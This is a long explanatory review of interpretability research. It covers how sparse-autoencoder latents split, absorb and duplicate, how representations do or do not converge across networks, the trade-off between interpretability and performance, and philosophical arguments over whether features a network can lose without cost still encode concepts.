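In splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a latent for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. When they enlarged the dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, three latents took its place. One responded mostly to the letters in such strings, one mostly to the digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. The network was the same in both cases, and this result does not show whether it has one base64 feature or three.

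Absorption leaves a general latent in place but stops it from firing on some inputs that have the feature. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the network represents "lion" by adding two directions, s for the first letter and l for the animal. An SAE could reconstruct this sum with two active latents, one for each direction, or with the "lion" latent alone, if that latent has the direction s + l. The reconstructions are identical, but the second uses fewer active latents, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The letter latent then fires for "lamp" and "letter" but not for "lion", although the network represents the first letter in all three words.

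An experimenter who removed the letter latent would find that the model could still identify the first letter of "lion", because another latent carries that information. The experimenter might mistake this for a spare copy in the network. More training data does not reliably reduce absorption, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less of it than the 500-million-token reference. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) explains why such mixing is hard to avoid. When features tend to occur together, latents that combine them can be more efficient. An SAE whose latents each represent one feature can then match the reconstruction only by being less efficient.

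### Dictionaries kept close to random

If recurring latents are a poor guide, researchers might judge a dictionary by its performance on standard tests. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether those tests can detect a dictionary that has learned very little in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, but kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

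| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from a description of it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAEs did almost as well on every test. They had latents for measurements and quantities, and for words that express kindness. A latent with a clear label is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found one of the network's own directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a similar problem with SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of their latents could still score well, but few latents recurred across seeds.

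A latent whose direction stays "near random" could still turn a good way towards something useful. If a direction of length 1 has a similarity of 0.8 with its start, it can have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder directions completely, the share of variance reconstructed fell to 0.58, and the fact-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The learned directions therefore contribute something, though full training and a small adjustment score almost the same on the standard tests.

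By the same arithmetic, if two latents start from unrelated directions and each turns as far as it can towards the same target, their similarity is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Two SAEs with such latents could therefore score nearly as well as fully trained ones while having hardly any latents in common with each other.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. The best design found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So SAEs can miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, but they do not conclude that SAEs are useless.

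### Several latents for one direction

A dictionary can also contain near-duplicate latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents. They call two latents redundant if their decoder directions are nearly identical. They also measured each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input. The ten latents that fired most often typically supplied 7.8% of the total, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The most dominant latents tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

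This is a problem for ablation experiments because removing the dominant latents ought to matter most. If two latents have the same direction and each contributes 3 units along it, removing one leaves half of the signal, which may be enough for later layers to work normally. The result would resemble the earlier example of two dog detectors, but here the network has only one direction, which the SAE represents with two latents.

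Zhang and Wang also point out that most evaluations give every latent equal weight, so a dictionary can have a good average interpretability score even when the few latents that contribute most to its reconstructions are the hardest to explain.

### What a missing latent can show

If a latent doesn't recur when the SAE is trained with another seed, or splits up in a larger dictionary, the network is the same and only the SAE's description of it has changed. The same applies when a general latent doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover, because another latent may have absorbed them. If a latent disappears after the model is pruned and a new SAE is trained, either the pruning or the new SAE may be the cause.

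Deleting a latent's direction from the network's activations, by contrast, changes the network's computation. If the output changes on realistic inputs, the network was using something that lies along that direction. This does not show that the latent is one of the network's own units, since another SAE might have divided the same region differently. If the output does not change, a duplicate or absorbing latent may carry the rest of the signal.

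Removing a whole region that recurs across seeds would be more informative than removing a single latent. In the clock example, deleting the latent for 4 o'clock leaves most of the information about time intact, but deleting the plane removes all of it, no matter which three latents an SAE placed there.

### Neurons in separately trained networks

Researchers can compare whole networks without the problem of dictionaries if they use the networks' own units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs across 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons had a clear counterpart in the other models, and those neurons were usually easy to interpret.

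Despite this low figure, the models may share more than 1–5% of their features. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of feature directions can make neurons respond to several things while the directions stay at right angles to one another. Two networks could therefore have the same features but spread them over their neurons in different ways. The result does show that individual neurons are mostly replaceable, since training can produce a GPT-2 of much the same quality in which nearly every neuron responds to something else.

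### Two ways to add around a clock

Modular addition, the remainder task that one of Prieto and colleagues' networks learned, allows a closer comparison because researchers can work out the whole computation. It is the arithmetic used on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that a small transformer solved the task by placing the numbers around circles and using sines and cosines to combine their angles.

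Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found that networks can solve this task in more than one way. A twelve-hour clock face illustrates the difference:

- The Clock method adds the two angles. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2.
- The Pizza method averages the two points. The average of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and the average of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9. Both pairs give a remainder of 6, and both averages fall on the line between 3 and 9. The network identifies the answer from the line, whichever end the average is on.

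On a single circle, the Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 12 and 6, because their average is the centre, which lies on every line. The network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could switch it from one method to the other, and that some networks used both at once.

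Researchers disagree about how much the two methods differ. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Both methods depend on circles, but even networks that use the same method can learn different circles when they start from different weights, so the task does not require any particular one.

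A trained network may still depend on the circles it has. Prieto and colleagues' network failed at nearly every sum without its sines and cosines. Researchers can test whether a particular network needs a feature by removing it, but to test whether the task requires that feature, they need to compare networks.

### One picture, two kinds of network

Two networks can also give the same output with very different internal organisation. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Every unit has an activation at every point, so researchers can display a unit's activations as a picture.

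Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and a program produced variations of them, over many generations. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the usual way to reproduce the same images. In the Picbreeder network for an image of a skull, units corresponded to meaningful parts of the design, and changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, comparable changes distorted the skull with no clear pattern. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it computes one thing in several separate pieces, and entangled, because unrelated things affect each other.

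A network that draws one picture is scored only on that picture, so differences in features may not affect the score. They appear when someone tries to modify the network. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may also have fractured representations, and that this may make them worse at generalising and at learning new things. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they compared a few tiny networks. They also looked mostly at individual units and weights, so a feature spread neatly across several units might look fractured too.

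### Evidence that networks converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks are becoming more alike. They propose that different models converge on a shared representation of the world because their training data all comes from the same world.

In one test, Huh and colleagues used about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model. They then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches with the vision models, although the two kinds of model had learned from different kinds of data. The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the agreement is real,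 but more than eight of the ten still differed. They leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenge part of this evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They show that some similarity measures rise simply because networks get wider or deeper. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

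Neither result shows whether the networks share features. If one network's activations are a rotated copy of another's, every item has the same neighbours in both, even if no single neuron matches. Items can also have the same neighbours in two networks that differ in finer details. A set of 1,000 varied pictures may contain only one or two crabs, so it can't be used to test whether two models distinguish the same kinds of crab. Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features tend to account for most of the variance, so two networks could look very similar and still differ in a feature that one of them needs.

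The evidence suggests that networks often represent similar broad relations between inputs but divide the computation differently among their units. A task therefore probably doesn't require particular individual units. The evidence doesn't settle whether all good networks need some common information, such as the difference between dogs and cats, in some form.

### Whether interpretability costs performance

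If many different networks can reach the same score, some may be easier to understand than others, and engineers could try to choose those. The online essay *Interpretability isn't Free* argues that making a network easier to understand should worsen its performance unless the network is also made larger. If training puts more concepts than neurons into a network because doing so lowers the loss, then forcing each neuron to have one meaning should raise the loss in a network of the same size and design. The essay calls this argument informal and expresses little confidence in it.

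Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested something close to this prediction. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it, replacing everything else with its average activation.

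The sparse model's mechanisms were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same loss on its training task. The mechanism for quotation marks had 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks and another registered their type. Removing the few components in a mechanism severely damaged performance on its task, so these models seem to have few spare copies of the components they need.

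When Gao and colleagues made models sparser without making them larger, the mechanisms became smaller but the loss rose. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller mechanisms and lower loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to compete with the most capable systems.

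Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, report much better interpretability with no loss of performance. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs* (2026), even put this in its title. Their method splits the units of an existing image model into smaller parts:

1. Find the image regions that activate a unit most strongly.
2. For each region, calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributed.
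3. Group the regions with similar contributions, on the assumption that each group represents one concept.
4. Create a subunit for each group and divide the original unit's incoming weights among the subunits.
5. Add the subunits together to recover the original unit.

Suppose a unit computes 2d + 3v − 1, where d comes from a dog detector and v from a violin detector. The method can replace it with two units, 2d − 0.5 and 3v − 0.5. Each responds to one concept, and they add up to the original value. In DINOv2, a widely used vision model, the score for similarity among a unit's top images rose from 36.2 to 64.9 with this method. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, whereas most of the SAEs tested lowered it by about one to seven points.

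Accuracy is unchanged because any division of the weights that adds up to the original, even a random one, leaves the output the same. The experimental finding is that coherence improved, though the coherence score depends partly on the model's own measure of which images are similar. A panel of vision-language models ranked the method second for coherence, behind an older technique that lowered accuracy to 78.3%.

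| | Gao and colleagues | Bağcı and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | They trained new models with very few connections | They divided the units of an existing model |
| Why performance was equal | They compared models with the same loss | The parts add up to the original units |
| How they measured interpretability | Number of connections needed for a simple task | Coherence of the inputs that activate each part |
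| Main cost | 100 to 1,000 times more computation | About eight times as many units to inspect |

The two findings are compatible. Gao and colleagues found a trade-off when they changed how the network computes. Bağcı and colleagues changed how it is divided up for inspection, so their result cannot show that a network built from separate, interpretable features would perform equally well. Both findings fit the essay's prediction that keeping the performance requires something larger. The subunits also have drawbacks, since many are active at once, some take negative values, and subunits from different units may represent the same concept. Merging these duplicates would simplify the description, but its parts would no longer add up exactly to the original.

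Sparse training can make even single weights easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse and ordinary models may also have more in common than their wiring suggests. Gao and colleagues found that one sparse model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would weaken this average and cause the model to close the list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Both kinds of model may therefore use a similar method, although the same error could have different causes.

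Even the sparse models did not separate completely into single concepts. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might remove this overlap, or that a small amount of it may always be useful to a network.

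## Whether a dispensable feature still encodes a concept

The evidence that networks can lose features cheaply conflicts with the usual view of what features are. Three claims cannot all be true:

- Every feature of a network encodes a concept.
- The network's performance depends on every one of those concepts.
- A network can lose some of its features at little cost to its performance.

If every feature encodes a concept and performance depends on every concept, losing any feature should make the network noticeably worse. Harmless losses contradict these claims only because the claims cover every feature and every concept. If only most features encode concepts, for example, the features a network can lose without performing worse might all be ones that don't. Few researchers would defend the claims in this strict form, but predicting that deleting a particular feature will do harm requires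 assuming something close to it.

### Features without concepts, and concepts without features

Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues in the essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that researchers often make two assumptions without noticing. One is the strong linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all or nearly all of their features as directions. The other is that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both are right, a long enough list of features would describe everything the network does. Like Barez and colleagues, Smith thinks the evidence supports only the weak version of the hypothesis.

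A feature may not match any concept. Smith's example is the counter a computer program uses to repeat a step a fixed number of times. A network might have a direction for such a count, and deleting it would ruin the calculation, but a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would probably not recognise anything in them. The example is hypothetical, and Smith claims only that it would be surprising if every feature made sense in terms of inputs and outputs. The sines and cosines in Prieto and colleagues' network are a similar but real example.

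A network can also act on a concept without having a feature for it. Smith takes this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such representation tacit. A chess program must move knights legally, but no part of it has to state the rule, because many separate mechanisms may together produce only legal moves. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero might rate one move above another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. The move is stronger, but the reasons may not be stored anywhere in the program. On this view, mechanisms are more basic than features, which are sometimes by-products of them. Deleting a direction could then barely reduce performance, even if performance depended heavily on the concept, because that direction never encoded the concept.

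The AlphaZero example shows only that tacit representation is possible. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights.

Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. In small Pythia models, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the inputs that activated them most strongly suggested something narrower. If a researcher labelled such a latent from those inputs, deleted it and tested the model only on similar text, they could miss its effect on grammar elsewhere.

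The strong hypothesis is hard to test. A commenter on the essay suggests that current methods may be unable to distinguish a network that uses only directions, some of which people cannot interpret, from one that represents some features in other ways. Smith replies that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a true set of features on which good SAEs should converge, and that he knows of no evidence for this even in toy models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides some evidence of convergence on artificial data, where SAEs reliably recovered the features that had their own directions. Dictionaries for real language models still differ in many of their latents.

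The dispute matters for AI safety because some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. That plan depends on the strong hypothesis, but finding examples of worrying features does not.

### Whether networks learn human concepts

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, criticise their colleagues in explainable AI (XAI) for presuming that networks learn human concepts just by learning to classify images or complete sentences. They give several reasons for doubt:

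- Training methods such as dropout push a network to spread information over many neurons.
- Cutting the neuron that supposedly represents wings in a bird classifier hardly changes its predictions for birds with different wings.
- People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, which is not a requirement in training a network.
- People face many different tasks, while a classifier has one and can often manage it with shortcuts.

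The points about dropout and wings partly undermine each other, because if dropout has spread the information about wings over many neurons, removing one of them should do little harm even in a network that represents wings. The points about communication and varied tasks are more persuasive for image classifiers than for language models, which learn from text that people wrote to communicate and have to continue text on almost any subject. A language model might still categorize things differently from people, but its training favors human concepts more than a bird classifier's does.

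### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples provide stronger evidence that networks use features without human names. These are inputs altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but a network gets them wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these alterations work because they change patterns that really do predict the label.

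They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This is the kind of definition that Elhage and colleagues considered too broad. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature's usefulness is

average of y·f(x)

A feature is robustly useful if this average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input.

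Suppose ear shape and a faint texture each take the value +1 or −1, and each matches the label on 90% of photographs of dogs and cats. Both have a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can make only invisible changes, the usefulness of ear shape stays the same. But the attacker can set the texture to the wrong value every time, which lowers the texture's usefulness to −1. Ordinary training uses unaltered photographs, so it doesn't reward the network for using ear shape rather than texture.

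To find out whether such fragile patterns are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were the only useful guide:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on many such photographs, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

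In one version they chose the new class at random. In another they used a fixed rule, such as changing every dog to a cat. They did this for CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

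Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because training images that show a dog are consistently labeled "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns that the alterations introduced and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A network's performance can evidently depend partly on features that don't correspond to concepts people have.

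Other researchers interpret these patterns differently. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people recognise, so these features may be more interpretable than they appear. Other fragile features respond to artefacts of the data set. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily an attacker could mislead the network. Training against attacks changed the amount of superposition in both the toy models and ResNet-18. If they are right, many attacks may exploit interference between ordinary features. But interference alone does not readily explain how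 a new network could learn to classify ordinary photographs from the altered ones, unless the new network has the same interference as the original.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples use no predictive pattern and only exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept this possibility. Their experiment requires only that useful but fragile patterns exist.

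The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use these patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them. People may miss the patterns because their vision is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image. If these limits are the only obstacle, the patterns are potential concepts. But if a concept is something a person can name and apply, a pattern nobody can perceive is not yet one.

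### Steering and natural abstractions

Researchers who think that features encode concepts can cite the effects of changing a feature. When Templeton and colleagues set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it previously would not have, and identified itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for brain sciences changed the model's choice of the most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

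*Representation in large language models* discusses these results together with a more exact test. Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from millions of games of Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal, and 99.98% were still legal when they retrained it on data that lacked a quarter of the possible games. Nanda and colleagues then trained a linear probe to read from the activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the activations to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board. A direction only accidentally connected with a square would be unlikely to have such a precise effect.

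These experiments show that some features match concepts closely enough for people to predict what changing them will do. They do not show this for every feature, and Smith accepts such results as evidence for the weaker hypothesis. The published successes may also be unrepresentative. A reader who had tested steering on many concepts told Smith that many did not steer well. A predictable effect also does not prove that the network has a separate unit for the concept, since Korznikov and colleagues' nearly random SAEs worked about as well as fully trained ones for changing single facts.

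Another defence of the link between features and concepts is the idea of natural abstractions, which holds that very different minds in the same environment may arrive at roughly the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025) models this mathematically with two agents that learn to predict the same environment, each with its own hidden variables. The paper calls these variables latents, but they are not entries in an SAE's dictionary. As the philosopher W. V. Quine argued, two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. But the paper gives conditions that guarantee that one agent's variables are a function of the other's, as a Fahrenheit temperature is a function of the Celsius one. If the conditions hold only approximately, this relationship is guaranteed only approximately.

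The theorem does not establish whether a real network's features meet these conditions. *Natural Latents* claims there is ample evidence of convergence between people, between AI systems, and between people and AI. Part of that evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who found only limited agreement between vision and language models.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes more cautiously that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge in some way, but that the extent is unclear. It lists three possible causes: training may favour simple representations, larger models have more possible solutions in common, and few representations may suit many tasks at once. The third agrees with Freiesleben and König's point about varied tasks, and suggests that a general language model is more likely than a bird classifier to share human concepts.

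Even if networks had all the concepts people have, they could still lose features and perform almost as well. Two networks could have the same concepts but store them in different directions and with different numbers of copies, so a shared concept does not make any particular feature indispensable.

### Concepts that a test does not need

The conflict also disappears if features encode concepts but the network's score does not depend on all of them. For example, a probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, but BERT could predict words without them there. A network can also lose one of two dog detectors without performing worse, because the other still detects dogs.

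How much Othello-GPT relies on a concept seems to change during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that near the end, when almost every empty square is a legal move, the model often computes its next move before it computes the state of the board. Deleting its representation of the board might therefore do much more harm early in a game than late.

This defence is problematic because it can explain any result. A deletion that hurts performance can be taken to show that the feature encoded a concept, while a harmless one can be explained by a spare copy in the network or a test that did not require the concept. The claim that features encode concepts would then predict nothing about the effects of deletions.

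To test the claim that a feature encodes a concept, a researcher has to say in advance which answers require the concept, remove every copy of it, and accept an unchanged score as evidence against the prediction. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to remove coarse word classes from BERT, the model could still predict visible words nearly as well. Anyone who had predicted that BERT could not do this task without word classes would have to give up the prediction or show that non-linear traces of them had survived.

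### Costs that the score leaves out

Losing features might also do more harm than it seems to. *Representation in large language models* gives an example of this, although the paper uses it for another purpose. A map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. It serves a driver who uses only highways as well as a perfect map would. If a test consists of highway trips, both maps get the same score, and the difference appears only when a trip includes a side street. Similarly, deleting AlexNet's bed unit did harm that hardly changed the overall score.

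The bed unit is a convincing case because the harm occurred where the unit's label would suggest. The claim that a loss must matter on some untested input is less convincing, because no finite test could refute it. Harm on rare or difficult inputs is also not enough to show that a network has lost a particular concept, since small errors throughout the network can change borderline answers too.

Losing features improves performance on some inputs. Ilyas and colleagues built another training set by altering images to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists attacks. Networks trained on these images in the ordinary way were much harder to mislead. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* notes that removing the fragile features also made networks less accurate on natural images. A claim about how losing a feature affects performance therefore has to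 specify the inputs.

### When information counts as representation

These positions also depend on what it means for a network to represent something. According to informational theories in philosophy, one thing represents another by carrying information about it, as a thermometer does about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that if carrying information is enough, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. By that standard, a feature would count as a representation even if no later layer used it.

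The usual measure is mutual information. For a property Z and activations h, it is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If half of a set of photographs contain dogs, the initial uncertainty is one bit. A detector that is right 90% of the time, for dogs and other photographs alike, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so carries 0.53 bits of information.

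Carrying information is a weak requirement because almost everything is correlated with something else. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but *Representation in large language models* argues that the map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

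- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property, which a researcher can show by training a successful probe.
- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher changes the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about that property, while probes for other properties give about the same answers. The output must then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses information about singular and plural, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. If the model instead switched to "was" 99% of the time, that would not be evidence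 that it uses this information, even if its score fell. Harding expects no harm on inputs where the property is irrelevant, so harm there suggests that the researcher has damaged something else. INLP would have this problem, because it removed much more from BERT than the intended property.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation by imagining that BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To check, a researcher could alter the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then became more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, its original activations had misrepresented the word. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "carrying information" in a sense that rules out such errors, because on his account a state can carry only true information.

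By these criteria, a network with two dog detectors can represent dogs even if deleting one doesn't affect its performance. A probe can still read the other detector, so the information is still there. Deleting both removes the information, and the network fails. It is less clear whether each detector represents dogs by itself. If a detector represents dogs only when deleting it alone makes the network worse, then neither detector does, although the pair does.

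*Representation in large language models* avoids this puzzle by requiring that a feature play a causal role in the network's behavior, instead of requiring that its removal harm performance. A dispensable feature can still play a causal role. Similarly, if a grease fire and a lightning strike set a house alight at the same time, each is a cause of its burning down, even though either would have been enough.

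Harding also holds that activations represent a property relative to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* objects that a map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just two particular ones. On this view, Othello-GPT can represent the board throughout a game even if it sometimes does not need that representation. For Harding, whether it represents the board may depend on which positions make up the task.

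So a property can count as represented even if it does not affect the score, and perhaps even if it does not affect behaviour on one task. This is harder to say of a property that could not affect any output, such as the unused difference between airplanes and dogs in the last layer of Yang and colleagues' network. The last layer represents this difference according to an informational theory, but not according to theories that require use. Yet Yang and colleagues could train a new classifier on the same activations that uses the difference. If representation requires use, attaching that classifier would make the layer represent the difference without changing any activations.

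### A student and an exam

A person can have a concept without needing it for a particular test, which makes it easier to accept that a network can too. Suppose a biology student can tell a fiddler crab from a rock crab, but the exam is only about plants. If the student forgot the difference the night before, the mark would be the same, but that wouldn't show that the student had never had the concept.

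The comparison works less well for a network that can do only one thing. The student could have shown the concept elsewhere, for example by pointing out crabs on a beach. People can ask a language model about crabs too, but they can't test an image classifier with five possible outputs in another way. To tell whether it distinguishes airplanes from dogs, researchers have to look for evidence in its activations and guess what they mean.

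Students also learn a great deal that has nothing to do with a particular exam. Training a network is more like giving it the same exam millions of times, and it doesn't directly favor learning a concept that never affects the result. If the network has such a concept anyway, the concept may have come from its inputs, for example, or developed as a step towards something that training does reward.

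Many deletion experiments involve concepts that the test does require. A network that has to recognise dogs may still do so after losing one dog detector because it has another way to recognise them. The right answer may also not depend on the concept at all. *Representation in large language models* describes a driver, Maha, who reaches a school from a new starting point. She might have a map in her head, but she might also have tried every route, or found that always turning right happened to work. A network that still gets the right answer after a deletion could likewise be using a shortcut that never involved the concept.

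### What remains of the intuition

Each way out of the conflict keeps a different part of the original expectation that losing features should hurt.

| Claim that someone rejects | What remains of the intuition | What would count against this position |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature encodes a concept | If a network loses a feature it needs, it performs worse, but people may have no name for what it lost | A complete account of the network's performance in terms of concepts that people can name |
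| Performance depends on every concept | If a network loses every copy of a concept that a test requires, its score on that test falls | An unchanged score after a researcher removes every trace of a concept that the test was known to require |
| A network can lose features at little cost | If a network loses a feature that encodes a concept, it does worse on inputs where that concept decides the answer, even if its average score barely changes | No harm on such inputs, when a researcher has chosen them before the deletion |

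The version that leaves out concepts is true almost by definition, because a network needs a feature only if removing that feature makes it perform worse. The versions that include concepts are more informative, but to test them, a researcher needs evidence other than the result of the deletion to show which answers depend on the concept.
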